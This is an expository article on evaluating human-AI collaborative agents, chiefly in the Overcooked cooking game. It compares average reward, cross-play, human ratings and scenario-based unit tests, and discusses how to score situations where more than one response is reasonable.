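# Human judgement and simple metrics in the evaluation of human-AI collaboration

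## How agents that work with people are scored

Research on human-AI collaboration studies agents that do a task jointly with a person, such as a robot that hands tools to a mechanic, a program on the same side as a player in a video game, or a language model that helps an analyst write a report. Anyone who builds such an agent needs a way to tell whether it is a good partner. Most researchers use a number that the task itself produces, because a computer can collect it over thousands of simulated games with nobody present. The alternative is to have people work with the agent and judge it, which is slow and expensive, and people do not always agree. Researchers dispute how much the task's number leaves out and whether human judgement makes up for it.

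The cheap number is usually reward, the points a task returns for success, which training pushes the agent to maximise. In a cooperative task with a shared reward, both partners receive the same points for every event, whoever caused it. At each step *t* the world is in a state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, its partner takes an action *b*, and both collect *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, given the state and sometimes the history. If the agent follows policy π and its partner follows policy σ, their expected score is

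*J*(π, σ) = E[ Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *b*ₜ) ]

where γ, a number of at most 1, can make later points count for less. The thing to notice is that *J* takes two policies. An agent has no score of its own, only a score with some particular partner, and most of the measures in this field differ in which partner they put in the second place.

### The Overcooked kitchen

The standard example is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup served earns both players 20 points. A cook can step in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. A test game lasts 400 time steps.

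There are five original kitchens, or layouts. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs. Coordination Ring is a loop, so both cooks need to go round it the same way. Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over a central counter is quicker than walking them round, though this is not obvious.

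Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the agent's best move depends on its partner. A person is standing near a finished soup and the dish dispenser, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The pair would do best if the person turned back for the onion and the agent fetched a dish and delivered the soup. But the person looks set to pick up a dish. An agent whose policy assumes an ideal partner heads for the dishes anyway, so both go for a dish and neither fetches the onion.

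Training an agent to work with a partner would be an ordinary learning problem if the partner's policy were known. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that one could then treat the partner as part of the environment and train the agent to do as well as it can there. But nobody can write down a person's policy, so researchers have to use a substitute.

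### Self-play and the missing guarantee

The simplest substitute for a human partner is a copy of the agent. In self-play, the two copies train together and both improve, without human data. This method has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and Dota, even though they never played against a human in training.

Carroll and colleagues attribute this to competition. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play pushes the agent towards a minimax policy, the policy with the highest worst-case score, *v*. Then *J*(π, σ) ≥ *v* for every opponent σ, because an opponent who departs from perfect play can only leave the agent's score unchanged or raise it. In their small example, the agent picks a branch of the game worth 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7.

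A shared payoff turns this around. Self-play now searches for the pair of policies with the highest joint score; call them π\* and σ\*. No pair does better, so *J*(π\*, σ) ≤ *J*(π\*, σ\*) for every partner σ. The self-play score is a ceiling, and nothing puts a floor under it. In the matching example the agent takes the branch that pays 8 if its partner does the expected thing. The partner goes the other way and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game. (Real training can stop short of the best pair, and then the ceiling is only approximate. In one starting position of Asymmetric Advantages, a self-play agent with a simulated human outscored two self-play agents together.)

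### Testing agents on imitation humans

To see how far the scores fall, Carroll and colleagues needed many human-like partners. They used behaviour cloning to build human models, programs that imitate a human player and stand in for people in training or testing. They recorded pairs of people playing together online, kept around 16 games per layout, and trained a small neural network to predict which of the six actions a player took in each situation. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. Even with this rule, the clones scored well below an average human on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

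The team divided the recordings in two and trained a clone on each part. One clone served as a training partner for a "human-aware" agent. The team held back the other, the proxy human, for the test.

Agents trained by self-play did very well with their own copies, but with the proxy human they had trouble matching even the bare clone. So did agents from a small population that had trained with one another. The human-aware agent did better than both. To check how far the proxy human's own weak play limited scores, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with it, which shows roughly what a well-prepared partner could achieve. That agent scored less than self-play agents do with themselves, so the proxy human did lower the score, but the agent still scored far more than self-play agents did with the same partner.

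Their explanation of what went wrong is informal, and they label it as speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. People use both, so the agent would wait for soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues then ran a study with 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it outscored the self-play agents (p = .01) and the population agents (p < .01). The effect was weaker than in simulation, and they guess that this is because people learn an agent's habits and work around them, which a fixed clone cannot do.

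The statistical results also depend on which games are included. The team discarded 41 games that were cut short or in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find out where it would fail. When they analysed all the data, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06), while the advantage over the population agents held. Excluding people who are not trying is reasonable if the aim is to compare typical performance, but it also removes some of the partners most likely to expose a fault.

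Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind reached a similar conclusion two years later. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes self-play agents as overfitted to their training partners and poor at generalising to people.

### Cross-play

Researchers can also test agents without human data through cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately or differ in design. If agents from two runs of the same training method cannot work together, there is little reason to expect either to work well with an unfamiliar partner. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents on each of Carroll's layouts and paired them in every combination. They then repeated the training with one change, starting practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself.

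| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In three layouts, the ordinary agents lose between 31% and 64% of their score when the partner changes. Most of the loss disappears when training covers more situations, which suggests that the agents failed mainly because they met unfamiliar states, and less because they had settled on incompatible conventions. Carroll and colleagues considered a similar explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely. The newer result is evidence against their view, but whatever the cause, a self-play score is a poor predictor of how well an agent will do with a new partner.

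Cross-play can also miss failures that occur when agents work with people. In Cramped Room the gap is 2 points, which is nearly perfect. But when Gessler and colleagues played in that layout with agents released by Carroll's team and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. These weren't the ten agents in the table, so the comparison is loose, but a pool of similar programs may never leave plates on the counters and so never test for this failure.

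High cross-play scores have since become much easier to get. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write Overcooked policies as code and revise each policy based on how it played with a copy of itself. On the first layout of OvercookedV2, a harder successor in which players lack some of the information they need, policies written by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with themselves and 191 with policies from independent runs. Policies from ordinary self-play training scored 172 and 36. Chirra and colleagues still call good cross-play between runs necessary but not sufficient for working with unseen partners.

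### Validation reward

Most of the argument centres on validation reward, the average reward an agent earns with test partners it was not trained with. These partners are usually human models. For an agent π and test partners *h*₁ to *h*ₖ, validation reward is the mean of *J*(π, *h*₁), …, *J*(π, *h*ₖ). Knott and colleagues used 20 partners. Ten were behaviour clones built from held-back recordings, and ten were hand-designed planners with adjustable habits, such as how often they pause or how far ahead they look.

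The field still scores agents by pairing them with a model trained to imitate people. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) compares four training methods by mean team reward with a behaviour-cloned partner. In the Cramped Room layout, the results are 148.76, 118.75, 93.13 and 40.00. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses its cloned human only for evaluation, as good practice requires. The clone is a small network fitted to the test portion of Carroll's 2019 recordings, which holds five games for most layouts and three for Forced Coordination.

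*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared plots of how real people and human clones, which are models trained to imitate people, played in three layouts. The clones did not cover the full range of human play, and the researchers concluded that scores with clones cannot give a full comparison between methods. Making the test partners more varied does not settle the matter because, as Chirra and colleagues point out, a pool can be diverse and properly held out from training and still not resemble anyone the agent will meet.

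### Asking people

The other instrument is the questionnaire. After a game, the person reads statements about the partner, such as "my teammate understood what I was trying to do", and marks agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). This is called a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who published the technique in 1932. Averaging the answers gives a teamwork rating. The format is easy to use, but it is also easy to read too much into the results. Two people who agree equally with a statement may mark different numbers, and the step from 3 to 4 may not mean as much as the step from 6 to 7.

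Other areas of machine learning had already turned to human raters when researchers came to doubt their automatic scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) had people choose between two summaries. ROUGE, a standard score based on overlapping words, agreed with those choices about 57% of the time for ordinary models and about 50% of the time, the same as chance, for models trained on human preferences. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) had crowd workers mark whether each chatbot reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. The researchers were surprised to find that an automatic measure of how well the model predicts the next word correlated closely with the human marks (R² = 0.93). *HYPE*, by Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), introduced a standardised test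 of how often people mistake generated images for real pictures.

Knott and colleagues, who proposed scoring Overcooked agents on a suite of hand-designed situations, cite all three as part of a growing trend away from simple metrics and towards human judgement. The chatbot result does not fit that trend neatly, because the simple metric agreed well with human ratings. However, the researchers knew this only because they had collected those ratings for comparison. Whether reward is a good proxy for teamwork must likewise be checked case by case.

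### Three objections to reward

People who distrust reward as a measure of teamwork are often making different complaints, and a remedy for one can leave the others standing.

An average can hide rare failures. An agent that scores 200 in 99 games and nothing in the hundredth averages 198, which ranks it above a steadier agent that always scores 190. Testing with real partners instead of simulated ones does not solve this problem. Suppose an agent breaks down in one game in a thousand. If sixty people each play five layouts, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 300 games will include a breakdown. With a million users, the fault would appear constantly. Knott and colleagues add that people often change their behaviour once an agent is in use, so even a very large study would not fully represent how people will behave with it. They had first tried testing with human partners, but found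 the results too noisy to learn much from without huge numbers of players.

Reward can also measure the wrong thing, and a bigger sample does not fix that. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they use it as a proxy for the ability to coordinate. The score counts soups, not whether the person could predict the agent, felt helped by it or would play with it again. In the Coordination Ring collisions, a person who learned to step aside would have raised the score, and the agent would have got credit for the person's patience. If people clearly prefer one of two agents with equal scores, as can happen in the card game Hanabi, either the score misses something or the preference is about something other than good play, and the ratings alone cannot show which.

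The last complaint is that a team total does not show who contributed what. Ten soups are worth 200 points whether the cooks made five each or one of them made all ten. Carroll and colleagues found that, on most layouts, an agent that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to play well, because the model kept earning the shared reward without its help. They had to begin with self-play and introduce the human model gradually. Even then, in one starting position of Asymmetric Advantages, the finished agent left most of the hard work to its partner. Forced Coordination avoided the training problem, because the team there scores zero if either cook does nothing. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports a related pattern in an Overcooked-style grid. Agents that had learned alongside a pool of self-play partners earned little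 when paired with one another, and the researchers suspect that the pool had taught them to free-ride.

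## Unit tests against average reward in Overcooked

Knott and colleagues took their remedy for hidden failures from software engineering. Programmers usually write unit tests, each of which gives a program an awkward input and checks that it produces the correct output, rather than averaging the program's results on typical inputs. In 2021 the team wrote a suite of unit tests for Overcooked and scored the same agents on both the tests and validation reward, to see whether the two measures would lead a developer to different conclusions.

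### Why playing more games is not enough

People adapt to an agent once it is in use. Players who notice that the agent always fetches the dishes may stop fetching dishes themselves, which puts the pair in situations that no earlier recording contains. Researchers can't sample those games in advance, and running more of the games they can sample is a slow way to find a rare fault.

The imaginary agent from earlier breaks down in 1 game in 1,000. If the games are independent, the chance that *n* test games contain no breakdown is (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, or about 0.82 for 200 games. A million games would contain about 1,000 breakdowns. A researcher would need about 3,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and may still miss it by looking only at the average. If a normal game scores 200 points and a broken one scores 0, a single breakdown in 200 games lowers the mean by 1 point.

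The noise that spoiled the team's preliminary trials with real partners makes this worse. In a hypothetical study where scores vary between games with a standard deviation of 50 points and two agents truly differ by 10 points, researchers would need about 400 games with each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A unit test avoids the wait by starting the game in the situation that causes trouble. The chance of a particular failure in an ordinary game is roughly

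P(failure) = P(situation arises) × P(agent fails, given the situation)

A unit test puts the agent in a chosen situation and measures how often it fails there. If an agent gets stuck half the time when there are plates on the counters, 50 runs are practically certain to show it, however rarely plates end up there in real games. But someone has to think of testing with plates on the counters, and the result doesn't measure how often that situation will arise in real games.

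Rohin Shah, one of the authors, told the podcast TalkRL that people should definitely play with the agents as well as run the tests. He described the tests as a simpler and more reproducible check that a developer can run more often.

### Building a test

The team looked for edge cases in the state of the kitchen and the behaviour of the partner, since the agent has to deal with both at once. They began with a list of situations. A soup might be ready with nobody delivering it, the counters might be full of objects, or the agent might be holding something useless. The partner might be an expert, a beginner, someone who always wants to deliver the soup, or someone who has stopped playing.

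They then turned each situation into one or two exact positions where the right move would be obvious to a person with enough time to think, and set a time limit for the agent to make it. They dropped situations where the right move was unclear, which they found were fairly rare.

They wrote several versions of each situation, with the agent, the partner and the objects on the counters in different places. Ordinary software might need only one or two tests per situation, but a trained agent can behave quite differently after a change that shouldn't matter, so a single starting position would give an unreliable score.

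Finally, the researchers watched trained agents play and played with them, deliberately doing things people rarely do. When this suggested a new kind of situation, they added it to the suite.

They developed the method on Carroll's original kitchens. To reduce the risk that it suited only those kitchens, they designed four new ones and wrote a new test suite for them, with ten types of test in three categories.

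In state tests, the correct response is about the same whoever the partner is. In one test, the partner is already holding a plate and the left pot still needs an onion. The agent is in the best position to fetch the onion and should do so.

In **partner tests**, the correct response depends on how the partner behaves. In one test, a partner carrying a soup stubbornly keeps to a route that the agent is blocking, so the agent should get out of the way. It might not need to if the partner were more flexible.

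**Partner tests with memory.** In these tests, the agent can only work out what to do from what has happened so far. For example, a partner who has left the keyboard looks, at any one moment, the same as one who has paused to think. An agent that keeps track of the game can tell that its partner won't deliver the soup, and should deliver it itself.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) also tests agents against partners with set habits. In one cooking scenario, the agent joins three cooks who each try to do every job. The agent should recognise that they aren't cooperating and work independently too.

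### Four kitchens and three changes to training

Each of the new kitchens creates a different difficulty. Bottleneck has a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time. Room is a large open space and fairly easy. In Center Objects, the quickest way to move things is through the middle, where there is usually space for only one cook. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach, but the cooks have to go around them to get anything else.

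The researchers recruited pairs of players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After removing games in which the players seemed disengaged, they had 28 to 31 games per kitchen, and trained behaviour clones on them.

All the agents in the experiment learned by playing with human models. The simplest agent had a single clone as its partner. The researchers then tried three changes that they thought might make agents more robust.

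They replaced the clone with a planner, which they call a Theory of Mind model because it can reason about what its partner is trying to do. The planner lists the jobs that need doing, picks one and moves towards it. Its settings control such things as whether it takes its partner into account and how likely it is to step back after a collision. The planner should behave sensibly in any situation, whereas a clone can go badly wrong in situations its recordings don't cover.

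Some agents practised with a population of human models, usually 20, and each game's partner was drawn at random. Some populations contained only clones, some only planners and some an equal mix of both.

The last change was to start practice games from positions that people had reached when playing with each other. Once an agent has found a good strategy, it has little reason to explore other positions, so it can be unable to respond well when a partner leads it into an unfamiliar one. The new starting points give it practice in positions that come up in human play.

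The team trained each version five times with different random seeds. They ran 50 trials on the unit tests and scored each agent by its share of successes. They measured validation reward with the 20 partners already described. They used this reward as a baseline to see whether the tests gave any extra information, not as a measure of robustness.

### Where the measures disagreed

| Change in training | Unit tests | Validation reward |
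|---|---|---|
| Start from human-visited positions | Higher in nearly every comparison | Same or lower |
| One planner instead of one clone | Higher on state tests, similar or lower on the rest | Nearly the same |
| Mixed population instead of 20 clones | About the same | Higher |
| 20 clones instead of one | Higher | Higher |
| 20 planners instead of one | Mostly the same or lower | Mostly the same or lower |

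Unit tests and average reward disagreed most clearly when agents started from positions that humans had visited. Test scores rose, while reward stayed level for agents that trained with clones and fell for agents that trained with planners. A developer who looked only at reward would have had no reason to keep the change. Knott and colleagues compare this to a known trade-off in image recognition, where making a classifier harder to fool can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. In Center Pots, however, agents that trained with a planner did worse on the partner tests when they started from human-visited positions.

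By contrast, Gessler and colleagues got much higher cross-play scores from a similar change. The likely reason is that their agents had only ever played with copies of themselves, so they lost a lot of reward in unfamiliar situations. Knott's agents had trained with human models and were then tested with more human models of the same two kinds, so they had less reward to recover, even if they still couldn't cope with rarer situations. If so, varied starting positions don't inherently reduce reward, and how much they appear to help depends on the test partners.

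The planner and the clone were nearly indistinguishable as training partners when judged by reward alone. In the unit tests, training with the planner could help an agent handle unusual states, but the agent was no better on the other measures and sometimes worse. The researchers took this to mean that it could act reasonably in more situations but was less capable in typical ones. The advantage on state tests disappeared once both agents started from positions that humans had visited.

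In a separate experiment on Counter Circuit, one of the original kitchens, they trained 20 agents, each with a different planner. Unit test scores and average reward both varied widely across these agents, and an agent's test scores often predicted its reward poorly.

The two measures did agree about populations. Training with 20 clones gave better results than training with one on every measure. Training with 20 planners was generally no better than training with one, and often worse. The team had expected variety to help in both cases and was surprised that it didn't. They guess that clones trained on the same recordings differ only slightly, while hand-picked planners differ so much that the agent could not learn to play with all of them. Increasing the number of planners further did slowly raise all the scores, up to the largest group they tried, 500. The measures should agree to some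 extent anyway, because an agent that gets better at the game overall should improve on both.

No agent trained with deep reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. That was a striking result in 2021, but the agents were small networks trained with the methods of the time, so their scores don't show how current agents would do.

### How much the disagreement proves

When two measures disagree, at least one is missing something, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A list of random numbers would also be uncorrelated with reward. The paper does not compare either measure with how well the agents went on to play with people, the obvious way to find out which is more useful.

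Some evidence suggests that the tests measure something real. The researchers predicted that starting positions that humans had visited would improve the state scores, and they did. They also tested their own planner, tuned to be as capable as possible. The table compares its results with those of the best clones and of planners they had fitted to human play.

| Player | State tests | Partner tests | Partner tests with memory | Validation reward |
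|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Planner at full ability | 86% | 95% | 75% | – |

The fitted planner earns only about 8% more reward than the clone but passes nearly four times as many state tests. This is good evidence that players with similar rewards can differ greatly in how they handle odd situations. It is weaker evidence that the tests measure good play correctly, because the same team designed the planner and wrote the tests. The planner works through a list of jobs, such as putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup, and many of the tests check whether the agent does one of those jobs. If the team were mistaken about good play, the same mistake could well appear in both the planner and the tests, and the planner would still score highly.

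The clone's low score is also hard to interpret, because the clone imitates real players but fails most of the tests. Knott and colleagues would attribute this to the clone's poor behaviour in situations its data doesn't cover, and I think that is probably most of the explanation.

But real players may also sometimes fail to do what the tests count as correct. Giving people the tests would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no human scores.

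The designers labelled some tests as memory tests because they thought a solution would need memory, but a high score on them doesn't show that an agent remembers anything. The planner keeps almost no record of the game, so the researchers expected it to do badly on these tests, yet it passed 75% of them. This is probably because the agent has to take over its partner's jobs in these tests, and an agent that does every job it sees will often pass without noticing that its partner has stopped playing.

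One of the disagreements in the first table probably arose from the choice of validation partners. The mixed training population and the set of validation partners each consisted of ten clones and ten planners. The individual models were different, but an agent trained with the mixture had practised with both kinds of partner it would meet in the test, while an agent trained only with clones had practised with one. Knott and colleagues say this is the most likely reason for the mixture-trained agent's higher reward, and the gain came entirely from the Bottleneck kitchen. This is a fair criticism of validation reward as people often use it, since the choice of test partners can favour one training method. But it is not strong evidence that average reward is a poor measure in general, because a different set of partners might have removed the disagreement.

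The tests have a weighting problem of their own. To estimate the harm an agent would do after release, a developer would need to add up, over all situations *i*,

expected harm = Σ *p*ᵢ *f*ᵢ *c*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is how often the situation arises, *f*ᵢ is how often the agent fails in it and *c*ᵢ is how much the failure costs. Unit tests estimate *f*ᵢ. When a researcher averages them, a situation counts for more if the suite happens to contain more tests of it, even if it almost never occurs. Shah accepted in the TalkRL interview that the tests may make developers too cautious, because some of the situations may never come up. Shah's reply was that nobody knows in advance which ones those are, and that a developer who did know could simply train the agent on them.

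A computer can run the whole suite with nobody present, but the tests still depend on human judgement. The researchers decided what counts as correct before any agent played. This has real advantages over asking players for ratings afterwards: every agent faces the same standard, and anyone who disagrees with a test can point to it and argue. The disadvantage is that a test can't pick up a problem that its designer never thought of, whereas a player who is annoyed by something unexpected can say so. (A later DeepMind project in a simulated household combined the approaches, replaying recorded situations and asking people to judge what the agent did next.)

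At most, the results show that average reward fails to capture robustness, which is narrower than the quality of collaboration. The tests mostly check whether an agent can keep the kitchen running when something odd happens. An agent could pass all of them and still be a partner few people would choose, perhaps because it keeps switching jobs without warning. The memory tests even give credit for taking over the partner's work, which is right when the partner has left but would irritate someone who is only thinking.

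### Averages and tests since 2025

Overcooked is still popular, but researchers mostly don't evaluate agents with unit tests. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that over 700 papers use the game to study coordination with new partners. Its main results are average scores with separately trained agents, with an agent trained to imitate people, and with 73 people who each played one short game per method. The players also gave the new method the best ratings for adaptability, frustration and interference. With 73 games per method, a breakdown that happens in 1 game in 1,000 would go unseen about 93% of the time.

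Other recent studies have a similar design. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) reports average performance with 20 participants and their rankings of the agents. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports mean normalised task scores from three training runs, and varies the style of its simulated partners to check robustness. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people each played three four-minute rounds, and the researchers compared team scores and questionnaire answers after filtering out inactive participants. One of Knott's memory tests simulates an inactive partner, so the filter removed the few games in which that situation might have come up naturally.

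Some papers add measurements that come closer to a test. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counts collisions per delivery in games with real people, and also asks them how fluent the coordination felt. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) makes the partner's play increasingly noisy and reports *R*(δ)/*R*(0), the fraction of the original reward the pair keeps at noise level δ. Unlike a single average, this shows how quickly an agent's performance falls as its partner becomes less predictable. But random mistakes are a poor substitute for the odd things people do. A partner who makes them is unlikely to insist on one route for a whole game, as a person might. Shah similarly said on TalkRL that simulated partners with added randomness usually still look artificial and don't require a very robust agent.

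Average reward can expose a lack of robustness if the failure is common enough. Knott and colleagues suggested that agents might need to train in many different kitchens to become properly robust to unusual states. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* trains agents this way and tests them in 100 computer-generated kitchens that they had not seen in training. Methods that train in a single kitchen do badly in nearly every game there, so their average reward is enough to reveal the problem without a special test.

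The main weakness of unit tests for finding rare faults is that someone has to imagine each situation. Knott and colleagues rejected the obvious alternative, training a partner to look for failures, because an Overcooked partner trained to lower the score can stand at the serving counter and block every delivery. No agent could do well with such a partner, so its failures reveal nothing useful. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) offer a way round this. They train the partner to lower the agent's score, but only with a policy that would be the best response to some possible teammate.

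In a small example game, the agent chooses A or B and its partner chooses C, D or E. If the partner picks E, both lose a point whatever the agent does. An unrestricted adversary always picks E, and the agent learns nothing from it. The new rule excludes E because it is never the best response to anything the agent plays. If the agent plays A, the adversary now picks D, which would be a good choice if the agent played B. This exposes a weakness, because the agent could have done better by sometimes playing B.

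Lauffer and colleagues used the method to find failures in already trained agents in several cooperative games. It doesn't completely replace human judgement. The rule guarantees that the partner's behaviour would make sense with some teammate, but not that a person would ever behave that way. The search also still identifies failures by low reward, so it would miss an agent that people dislike but score well with.

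Tests like Knott's have become more common for agents built on language models. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluation of these agents still focuses too much on results and too little on the behaviour that produced them. In one of their examples, from robotics, researchers restricted a controller to turning motors fully on or fully off. It matched conventional controllers on the standard benchmarks, even though that behaviour could damage the hardware of a physical robot.

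*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Each of the 101 tasks has a scripted user who gives out information gradually and interrupts with prepared situations. In one, the user changes an earlier requirement partway through, and the agent should adjust the rest of its work. In another, the user asks the agent to bundle sensitive files as if this were routine, and the agent should recognise the possible leak. Every situation has a stated correct behaviour and a checklist. In these respects, *RealCLI* is very close to a partner test in Overcooked. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) likewise uses a scripted teammate who causes a problem, and checks the outcome with code.

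Liu and colleagues score the finished task separately from the collaboration, and the two often diverge. Models with identical success rates on the tasks can differ sharply in how they deal with the user. To get a high combined score an agent has to do well on both, because the researchers multiply them:

*J* = *R* × *S*

*R* is the share of tasks the agent completes, and *S* is its collaboration score. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks with a collaboration score of 0.25 gets a *J* of 0.20, while one that completes 60% with a score of 0.5 gets 0.30. The highest *J* among the 33 tested combinations of model and software was 37.6%.

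An agent has to satisfy every item on the checklist to pass an individual situation, but the scoring is more lenient about consistency. An agent that passes a type of situation in at least 75% of the tasks where it comes up gets full marks for that type, so one that leaks sensitive files one time in four could score the same as one that never does.

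## When more than one response is reasonable

Knott and colleagues left unclear cases out of their tests. A small change to their plate-and-onion test would create one. In the original, the partner already holds a plate, so the agent should fetch the onion. If the partner's hands were empty, the pair would need both, and the agent could sensibly fetch either. The better choice depends on what the partner is about to do, and perhaps on which job the partner prefers.

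The researchers left out the ambiguous cases to keep the suite simple, and because the remaining tests were hard enough for the agents of the time. They thought better agents might need to be tested on the ambiguous cases too, and suggested listing a few "reasonable" actions and passing an agent that takes any of them. But a developer may learn very little from such a test.

### Three ways to mark the same choice

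Suppose 60% of partners always fetch the plate and 40% always fetch the onion. The agent should fetch whichever item its partner doesn't. Before the test, every agent plays a few rounds with its partner, so it can see which item the partner fetches.

Three imaginary agents take the test. One always fetches an onion, one picks at random, and one notices the partner's habit and fetches the other item. The table gives the share of tests each would pass under three marking rules.

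| Agent | Only the onion counts | Either item counts | The item this partner won't fetch counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fetches an onion | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Adapts to the partner | 60% | 100% | 100% |

If only the onion counts, the agent that ignores its partner gets full marks, even though it clashes with 40% of partners. The adaptive agent fails with exactly those partners, because it correctly fetches a plate. Accepting either item is fairer to the adaptive agent, but it also gives full marks to the random agent, which clashes half the time. This test would still fail an agent that stands in a corner. Only the last rule ranks the agents by how often they would work well with a partner.

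The earlier rounds matter as much as the marking. Without them, no agent could tell the two kinds of partner apart. An onion would then be every agent's best guess, and it would be fair to mark only an onion as correct.

Reporting results separately for each kind of partner also helps, because the averages of 60% and 50% don't show how the two agents differ. The agent that always fetches an onion passes with every plate-fetcher and fails with every onion-fetcher, while the random agent passes half the time with either kind.

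### Why the right response can be unclear

Sometimes the right response depends on a plan that the agent can't see, such as the partner's plan to fetch the plate. An evaluator can show the agent some of the partner's earlier play, as the memory tests in Overcooked do, or let the agent ask. If the agent had a fair chance to learn the plan, the evaluator can mark its response as right or wrong.

People can also want different things. One person likes to cook and another would rather carry plates, and knowing both people's plans doesn't make either preference correct. If ten raters watch the same scene, six might want the agent to fetch the onion and four the plate. A test based on the majority view would accept only the onion, so it is better to use several raters and report the split. The evaluator could then show the raters more of the partner's earlier play and ask again. If they agree this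 time, the first split probably came from missing information. If they still disagree, they probably have different tastes, and the agent should be judged on whether it suits its particular partner.

A single action is weak evidence of what a partner wants. Someone who takes a step towards the plates may have pressed the wrong key, and someone who pauses may be thinking. An evaluator can run the same opening several times, with a partner who carries on, one who turns back and one who does nothing more. Waiting for a moment is often sensible when a partner hesitates, but an agent that waits will fail a test with a tight time limit.

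### Counting the cost of a wrong guess

Marking each choice as a pass or a fail treats all clashes as equally bad, which they usually aren't. If both cooks bring an onion, one of them can put it in the pot and the other has 20 time steps to find a plate while the soup cooks. If both bring plates, the soup can't even start cooking. An evaluator can take account of this by measuring how much the agent loses compared with the best possible response to each type of partner:

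loss(π) = Σ *P*(*h*) [ *J*(BR(*h*), *h*) − *J*(π, *h*) ]

Here *P*(*h*) is the share of partners of type *h*, BR(*h*) is the policy that does best with that type, and *J* is still the expected score of a pair. Carroll and colleagues got a rough estimate of the first *J* for their proxy human when they trained an agent directly with it.

Suppose a second onion wastes 2 time steps and a second plate wastes 10. If we measure the loss in time steps instead of points, the agent that always fetches an onion loses 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 steps on average, the agent that always fetches a plate loses 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the random agent loses 3.4. For an agent with no information about its partner, fetching an onion is much safer than the 60–40 split suggests.

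The number of steps lost to each mistake also affects how much evidence an agent should have before it changes its plan. Suppose people break their habit one time in ten, and the agent has seen its partner fetch an onion once. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this partner is an onion-fetcher rises from 40% to 86%, and the chance that the partner fetches an onion next time is about 79%. If the agent fetches an onion too, it expects to lose 0.79 × 2 ≈ 1.6 steps. If it fetches a plate, it expects to lose 0.21 × 10 ≈ 2.1. So it should still fetch an onion, even though its partner probably will as well. After it sees two onions in a row, the expected losses are about 1.8 steps for the onion and 1.1 for the plate, so it should switch to the plate. A test that showed the partner's habit only once and accepted only the plate would therefore fail an agent that had chosen well.

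This kind of scoring needs a list of partner types and a guess at how common each one is, and the result can change with both. It also excludes anything the reward doesn't measure. For example, an agent that always takes over carrying plates may not lower the team's score, even if its human partner enjoys that job.

### Varied human partners in Moving Out

People in experiments adopt different but equally workable plans. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Out*, built a two-player simulation in which players move objects into a goal area. One player can move small objects alone, medium objects move faster with two players, and large objects need both. Thirty-six students played in pairs on 12 maps and produced over 1,000 usable recordings.

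On one map, many pairs moved two small objects first, then came back to carry a medium one together. Others started with a medium object. Either plan works if both players follow it. But agents trained to imitate the recordings sometimes mixed the plans, with one going for a medium object while the other went for a small one. A test that accepted either first move would pass both agents, so the evaluator has to look at their moves together to see the mistake.

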